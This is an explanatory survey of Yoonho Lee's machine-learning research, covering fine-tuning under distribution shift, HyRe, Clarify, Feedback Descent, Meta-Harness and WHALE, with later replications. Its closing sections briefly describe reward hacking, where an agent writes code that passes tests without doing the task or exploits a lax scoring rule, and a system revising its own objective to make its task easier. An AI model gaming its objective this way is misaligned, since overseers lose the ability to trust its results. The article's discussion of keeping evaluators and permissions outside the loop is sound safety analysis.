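When labelled examples from the new setting are available, researchers can also fine-tune the model on them, usually by retraining the last few layers. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) found in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* that the best layers to retrain depend on the kind of shift. Lee and Annie Chen contributed equally, and their co-authors included Finn, Percy Liang and Huaxiu Yao, who had also worked on the DivDis paper. For noisy or otherwise corrupted images, retraining only the first block of layers beat retraining the whole network by almost 3% on average. A middle block was best when familiar categories contained new kinds of objects, and the last layer was best when the relation between features and labels changed.

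Lee and colleagues argue that this happens because each kind of shift affects only one stage of the processing, so changing the other layers with little data mostly overwrites useful knowledge. On tissue images from new hospitals, where the lighting differs, retraining just the first layer gave 95.6% accuracy, compared with 92.3% for retraining everything. The advantage shrinks as more data becomes available. A person has to choose which layers to retrain, whereas the MT-net learned across many tasks which parts of its weights to update. Lee and colleagues tried two automatic ways to pick the layers, but neither beat the best manual choice.

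Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, returned to the idea of many heads on one network. Their method, HyRe, adapts reward models, which score a chatbot's answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. People want different things, so a dataset that pools their preferences supports several interpretations. HyRe trains 100 heads on such data. It has no penalty for agreement, and instead adds the output of a fixed random network to each head to keep the heads different. A new user then labels a few comparisons between answers, and head k gets the weight

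wₖ = exp(−Lₖ) / Σⱼ exp(−Lⱼ)

where Lₖ is the number of comparisons it got wrong. A head with no mistakes counts about 7.4 times as much as a head with two. The final score is the weighted average, and none of the network's own weights change.

On RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, a model with 2 billion parameters scored 88.4% in its original form. With HyRe it scored 86.5% after one example from each test distribution, 88.5% after five and 89.7% after ten, so it took five examples to recover the accuracy lost by adding the heads. HyRe did not improve accuracy on four datasets with other kinds of shift, including satellite images and wildlife photographs. Lee and colleagues suspect that no combination of heads could produce the right behaviour on those datasets.

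In the paper's ethics statement, Lee and the co-authors say they expect better preference learning to help AI alignment, but they warn that someone could supply examples that steer a model toward harmful preferences. They recommend filtering the examples and logging how the model adapts.

Eric Mitchell, another HyRe co-author, led Lee and others in developing *DetectGPT* (2023). The method makes slightly rewritten versions of a passage and checks whether a language model assigns the original a higher probability, which tends to happen when the model wrote it. In October 2023, *Fast-DetectGPT* introduced a more efficient version based on conditional probabilities.

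### Correcting a classifier in words

DivDis and HyRe both learn what a person wants from labels. *Clarify* (2024), which Lee wrote with Michelle Lam, Helena Vasconcelos, Michael Bernstein and Finn, all at Stanford, instead lets people describe a model's mistakes in words. Its interface shows images from one class, with those the model got right on one side and its errors on the other. The user completes a sentence about what the model often gets wrong, for example with "red" if it keeps mistaking red squares for ovals. CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image, then splits the images by whether they fit the description. If the split doesn't separate the errors well, the user can try another phrase.

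Clarify uses the final description to split the training images of that class in the same way, and retrains the last layer to minimise

max( L(images that match), L(images that don't match) )

This is the loss on whichever group the model currently handles worse, so the model can't do well by relying on the feature that separates the groups.

In a study, 26 non-experts spent an average of 2.7 minutes on each dataset. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 63.4% with ordinary training to 69.8%, while average accuracy fell from 96.0% to 84.1%. On CelebA, where the task was to recognise blond hair, worst-group accuracy rose from 31.1% to 83.7%, although balancing the classes alone gave 65.8%. These figures use each person's best description, so a typical first attempt would probably do worse.

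Lee and colleagues then used Clarify themselves on ImageNet and found 31 spurious features. One model, for example, recognised sliding doors in buildings but not on cars. Retraining without new images raised average accuracy on the difficult groups from 21.1% to 28.7% and lowered overall accuracy by only 0.2%. Lee has since presented Clarify as showing that people can tell a model more about its mistakes in words than with labels.

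## Learning from written feedback instead of scores

Clarify used a person's written feedback only to sort the training images, then trained the model with ordinary gradient descent. In Lee's research since 2025, written feedback goes directly to a language model that can act on it.

In reinforcement learning, a common way to train language models, an evaluator gives each of the model's attempts a single number as a reward, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say*, a post about Lee's work, compares this to judging a cake. The judge likes the ganache and wants more cherries but writes down only "4/5", so the baker may have to bake many more cakes to learn about the cherries. A five-point rating carries at most about 2.3 bits of information, and a choice between two candidates at most one. An AI agent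 doing research, by contrast, may run for 5 to 30 minutes per task and leave a log of every tool call and error. Giving a reward at every step wouldn't solve the problem, because a number still doesn't explain what went wrong.

Lee also argues that a system should keep some of what it learns as text, such as prompts, notes and code. Training stores knowledge in the weights, where new lessons can overwrite old ones. Text stays the same until someone edits it, and a language model can use it without retraining. The Stanford AI Lab post calls this "early territory" and presents text as a complement to weight training.

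Lee's homepage, as of June 2026, lists three research directions. The first is building better text optimizers, which are methods that improve a prompt, program or other text against a given objective. The second is working out what the objective should be. The third is developing a theory of text-space learning, which Lee thinks works surprisingly well even though its properties are poorly understood. Most of the published work so far is in the first direction.

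### Feedback Descent

Lee, Boen and Finn (2025), in *Feedback Descent*, presented an algorithm for improving any text that is easier to judge than to write. It alternates between two steps:

new candidate = Editor(best so far, comments)

(verdict, comment) = Evaluator(new candidate, best so far)

The editor is a language model. The evaluator, which can be another model, a program or a person, must pick the better candidate and give a reason. If the new candidate wins, it becomes the best so far and the list of comments is cleared. If it loses, the comment joins the list so that the editor can account for the failure in its next attempt. No model's weights change. The version in the Stanford AI Lab post keeps several top candidates and all the earlier feedback.

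The post's main example is drug discovery, where the aim is to find a small molecule that binds tightly to a chosen protein. Chemists can write a molecule as a line of text, and a docking program can predict how well it binds. The objective combines this prediction with a measure of drug-likeness between 0 and 1:

score = binding strength − 10 × (1 − drug-likeness)

One candidate molecule for the protein ADRB1 has a binding strength of 6.8 and a drug-likeness of 0.824, which give it a score of about 5.0. Another, metoprolol, is an existing drug that blocks this protein. It binds more strongly, at 7.1, but its drug-likeness is 0.714, so it scores only about 4.2. An optimizer given only the scores would favour the first molecule and have no information about metoprolol's stronger binding.

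The written feedback also shows that the first molecule has no basic amine, a nitrogen group that lets metoprolol bond strongly with one part of the protein. A chemist could conclude that the next candidate should keep the first molecule's ring structure and add an amine. The editor can infer this too, since it has the same information.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on six proteins. For all six, it found molecules that scored above the 99.9th percentile of a database of about 260,000 compounds, and for three it beat the best molecule in the database. It also outscored every other optimizer tested, including ones designed for molecules. On average, it used 3.8 times fewer docking calls than REINVENT, a reinforcement-learning method for molecular design. TextGrad, which also uses written feedback but considers only the latest molecule, did much worse over 1,000 steps, so keeping a history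 seems to matter as well as using written feedback.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using written feedback instead of scores, because the language model also received background information about each protein and comparisons with known compounds, and it had probably learned a good deal of chemistry in training. The scores are also predictions from a simulator, and nobody tested the molecules in a laboratory.

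The results on prompts were closer. The first version's abstract claimed that Feedback Descent outperforms GEPA, a leading prompt optimizer, but its results section called the two competitive, as did the later post. The numbers support the weaker claim, since with each of two language models, Feedback Descent beat the standard version of GEPA on two of four tasks and lost on the other two. It beat a reinforcement-learning baseline on all four tasks with the one model for which that comparison was available.

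Lee and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for written feedback. They treat each candidate as a point in a space with d dimensions, one for each way in which candidates can meaningfully differ. If the comments point toward improvement on average, the expected error after N evaluations is at most (1 − α)^N times the initial error, where α depends on the quality of the comments and not on d. If they instead pick the best of N random points, the error shrinks no faster than N^(−2/d). At that rate, halving the error when d = 20 takes about 1,000 times as many points.

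The proof assumes that the comments point the right way, which is the most doubtful part. Random sampling is also a weak baseline, because a method that uses only scores can estimate a slope by trying small changes. On smooth problems, the number of evaluations such a method needs grows roughly in proportion to d. Lee and colleagues call their model highly idealized and use it only for intuition. They also say the method's main practical limitation is that it needs a strong evaluator.

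RLAD, a paper Lee co-authored for ICLR 2026, uses reinforcement learning to update language models' weights, training the models to discover "textual abstractions" for reasoning problems and then use them. Lee presents it as evidence that pure text can hold information useful for solving such problems. The training still relies on rewards, so Lee has not given up scalar rewards despite objecting to them.

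### Meta-Harness

A language model's performance also depends on its harness, the code around it that determines its inputs, memory and available actions. Engineers usually improve a harness by reading logs of failures and changing the code. In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) gave this job to a coding agent, a language model that can run commands and edit files.

The co-authors included Finn, Omar Khattab of MIT and Kangwook Lee of the South Korean company KRAFTON. Khattab had helped create GEPA and DSPy, a system for building and optimizing programs that call language models. KRAFTON's AI team had co-developed Terminus-KIRA, one of the harnesses the coding experiment started from.

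The search begins with a few existing harnesses. The system runs each one on a set of tasks and saves its code, scores and full logs in a folder. The agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, searches these files for the causes of failures and writes new harnesses. The system tests them, saves the results and repeats the process, typically for about 20 rounds and 60 harnesses. At the end it keeps the best harness, or several if there is a trade-off between accuracy and cost. The model that performs the tasks never changes.

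One evaluation can produce up to 10 million tokens of logs, far more than fits in a model's context window. The agent therefore chooses what to read, and in the most demanding experiment it opened a median of 82 files per round. Lee and colleagues count Feedback Descent among the methods that compress their feedback too much for this job. They tested the point on text classification by varying the information available to the agent:

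| Information about earlier harnesses | Median accuracy | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Code and scores | 34.6% | 41.3% |
| Code, scores and written summaries | 34.9% | 38.7% |
| Code, scores and full logs | 50.0% | 56.7% |

This is probably the best evidence for Lee's view that learning systems discard information too early. It also narrows the claim, because the benefit came from the detail in the logs. The summaries were text too, and they gave almost no benefit. The search still picks the best harness by an ordinary score, so the logs improve the proposals without replacing the reward.

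On unseen test examples from the same three datasets, the chosen harness averaged 48.6% accuracy. That was 7.7 points more than Agentic Context Engineering, a hand-designed system for managing a model's context (also abbreviated ACE, but unrelated to the ACE method for diverse classifiers). The chosen harness also used less than a quarter as much added context. Most of the gain came from predicting criminal charges from case descriptions, where accuracy rose from 29% to 45%. On a chemistry dataset, the chosen harness was two points worse.

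In mathematics, the agent designed a way to retrieve useful examples from more than 500,000 solved problems. On 200 olympiad-level problems, this raised accuracy by an average of 4.7 points across five models, four of which were not used in the search for this design. But a standard keyword search raised accuracy by 3.4 points, so the new design added only 1.3 points.

The third test was TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 long tasks that an agent completes through the command line. In March 2026, the harness that Meta-Harness found for Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76.4%, second among the leaderboard's entries for that model. ForgeCode scored highest at 81.8%, but Lee and colleagues couldn't reproduce its score from the public code. With the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, Meta-Harness came first with 37.6%, ahead of the agent Goose, at 35.5%.

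These leads amount to about two tasks or fewer, and the search used the same 89 tasks as the final test. Lee and colleagues defend this as normal practice on a small and expensive benchmark, and they checked the code for answers to specific tasks. Even so, the scores don't show how well the harnesses would do on new tasks.

The rankings are also out of date. By August, researchers were using a revised version, Terminal-Bench 2.1, with newer models. In *Task-CoEvolve*, Miyai, Aizawa and Yamasaki (2026) at the University of Tokyo ran Meta-Harness on it with GPT-5.6 Luna, and the pass rate rose from 52.8% with the better starting harness to 62.9%. They also repeated the text-classification search three times and got the same average as the original paper, 48.6%. This is useful independent support, although the Terminal-Bench result again comes from choosing the best candidate on the test tasks.

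### When the weights have to change

Meta-Harness doesn't change the model's weights, and WHALE tests how much this matters. Haechan Kim led the work at KRAFTON, with Yoonho Lee and Kangwook Lee among the co-authors. The method alternates between training the weights under the current harness and using Meta-Harness to find a better harness for the updated model. In the training phase, the model makes eight attempts at each problem and learns only from those that reach the right answer.

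Kim and colleagues ran the mathematics test on a small model with 2 billion parameters, using problems from the AIME, an American high-school competition. Harness search alone reached 0.42% accuracy, weight training alone 15.42% and WHALE 24.79%. Almost 96% of the original model's answers hit the length limit. Harness search tested caps on response length and a final step to recover an answer, but neither stopped the model from writing too much. Weight training taught it to write shorter solutions.

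After one short round of weight training, harness search raised the share of responses with a readable final answer from 0.83% to 4.38% over 4,608 attempts. Without the training, ten times as many attempts had raised this share by only 0.63 percentage points.

By contrast, on questions that required searching Wikipedia, harness search alone matched the best accuracy of weight training with about 6% as many attempts, not counting the coding agent's work. Changes to the harness led the model to retrieve a document containing the answer 61% of the time, up from 27%. Weight training was better at teaching the model to extract the answer from the document. WHALE again beat both methods.

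So editing text can give a model better information and tools, but the model needs enough skill to use them. This limits how far learning in text alone can go, at least with small models. A larger model might have written shorter solutions when told to, but Kim and colleagues leave tests on larger models to future work. Their figures are all somewhat optimistic because they report each method's best result on the test set during training.

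The order of the updates mattered too. One long round of weight training followed by one long harness search reached only 15.63% in mathematics. During that harness search, the score on the 256 search problems kept rising, but accuracy on the test problems improved by just 0.21 points. Short alternating rounds gave each component less time to adapt too closely to its own training problems or to a version of the other component that was about to change.

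### New abilities or more reliable ones

A better harness might let a model solve new problems, or it might make the model more consistent on problems it could already solve sometimes. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), from the chip company FuriosaAI and two universities, call the first effect expansion and the second elicitation. Their October study, *Elicitation or Expansion?*, separated the two by giving each system many attempts at every task. A model that solves a task 10% of the time will almost certainly solve it at least once in 64 independent attempts. A harness that raises the rate to 90% therefore greatly improves the first-attempt result but barely changes the 64-attempt result.

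They ran Meta-Harness with a newer proposer, Claude Opus 5. On the criminal-charges dataset, the optimized harness improved first-attempt accuracy by about 25 points, but the gain with 64 attempts was only 3 points. The original harness had solved 53 of the 100 cases at least once, and the optimized one solved 49 of those and 7 others. About five-sixths of the first-attempt gain came from the 49 cases that both harnesses solved.

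The pattern was similar on hard questions that required combining several documents. The original harness solved 70.7% of them at least once in 128 attempts, and the optimized harnesses solved between 70.7% and 73.2%. A model four times as large solved 78.0% with the original harness. Rerunning the search with more emphasis on hard questions improved results on the first attempt, but the share solved within 128 attempts stayed at 73.2%.

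There was also some real expansion. One question was about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The original harness repeated the question as its second search query, and in 128 attempts it never found the page it needed. The optimized harness searched for the film that the first query had identified, found the page 125 times and answered correctly 122 times. On hard tasks that involved operating simulated apps, the share solved at least once rose from 82.5% to between 88.9% and 92.1%. Expansion seems most likely when a harness changes what information the model can reach, which agrees with WHALE's results on Wikipedia questions.

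*SIA* (Hebbar and colleagues, 2026), another project that updates both harness and weights, similarly describes most earlier harness edits as practical fixes, such as reading outputs and retrying failed steps, that rarely add reasoning about the subject. These fixes still help a user who needs the first answer to be right. They matter less for Lee's larger aim of systems that keep improving over long periods, because such systems would eventually need to solve tasks they previously could not.

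The new study also casts doubt on how well the harnesses transfer. Lee and colleagues had reported that theirs beat Agentic Context Engineering on nine new datasets, with an average accuracy of 73.1% against 70.2%. On three new datasets, Younghyun Kim and co-authors found small first-attempt gains on two, and losses of 6 to 11 points on all three with 64 attempts. They traced one kind of error to the harness's code, which used a template that allowed several labels. This suited criminal charges, but not bank enquiries that needed exactly one label. The two studies used different models and harnesses, so they don't directly contradict each other. The template error supports Lee and colleagues' point that overfitting is easier to find in code than in weights.

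### The cost of searching and the choice of objective

Harness search is cheap compared with training a large model, but in the August tests by Miyai and colleagues, a ten-round search on Terminal-Bench 2.1 still took 22.2 hours and cost $117 in fees for the model doing the tasks. Much of that time and money was wasted on tasks that every harness solved or none did, which don't help in comparing harnesses.

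Task-CoEvolve tests each new harness on only 20% of the tasks, favoring those that earlier harnesses solved about half the time. If they solved a task with frequency p, its chance of selection depends mainly on p(1 − p). The method then corrects for this uneven selection to estimate the score on the full set. It reduced the cost to $30 and the time to 11.5 hours, and the final harness solved one task fewer. In text classification it scored 49.3%, slightly above the full search. Miyai and colleagues suggest that the full search may have overfit by using the same tasks repeatedly, though the difference is within the variation between runs.

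Lilian Weng, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, reviewed this field in *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement* (July 2026). Weng takes Meta-Harness as evidence that a strong coding agent can explore the same designs as human engineers, but expects such methods to work best where success is easy to measure, and warns that many research questions have no fast or precise test. A search may also exploit flaws in its objective. For example, an agent rewarded for passing software tests may write code that passes them but doesn't perform the intended task.

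Even a simple scoring rule can reward the wrong thing. For the document questions, the usual rule accepts only an exact match, so "Marcy Playground was formed first" counts as wrong when the expected answer is "Marcy Playground". Younghyun Kim and colleagues found that a model with 32 billion parameters scored below one with 8 billion under this rule. They switched to a more lenient rule, which reversed the order. A harness search using the original rule could have gained many points just by shortening the answers. Richer feedback wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because it can help an optimizer find the weaknesses in its objective faster.

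Lee also writes on the homepage that as models become able to improve on almost any reasonable fixed objective, the bottleneck shifts to deciding what to optimize. Lee proposes letting the objective change along with the system. New results would expose flaws in the current objective, and the revised objective would guide the next round of search.

Weng would keep the evaluator and permission controls outside the loop that changes the harness, with held-out tests and human review of important decisions. Weng's and Lee's proposals are compatible if people approve each change to the objective. A system that can revise the objective by itself may also be able to make its task easier. Feedback Descent, Meta-Harness and WHALE all use fixed objectives, so their results can't show whether Lee's proposal would be safe or effective.
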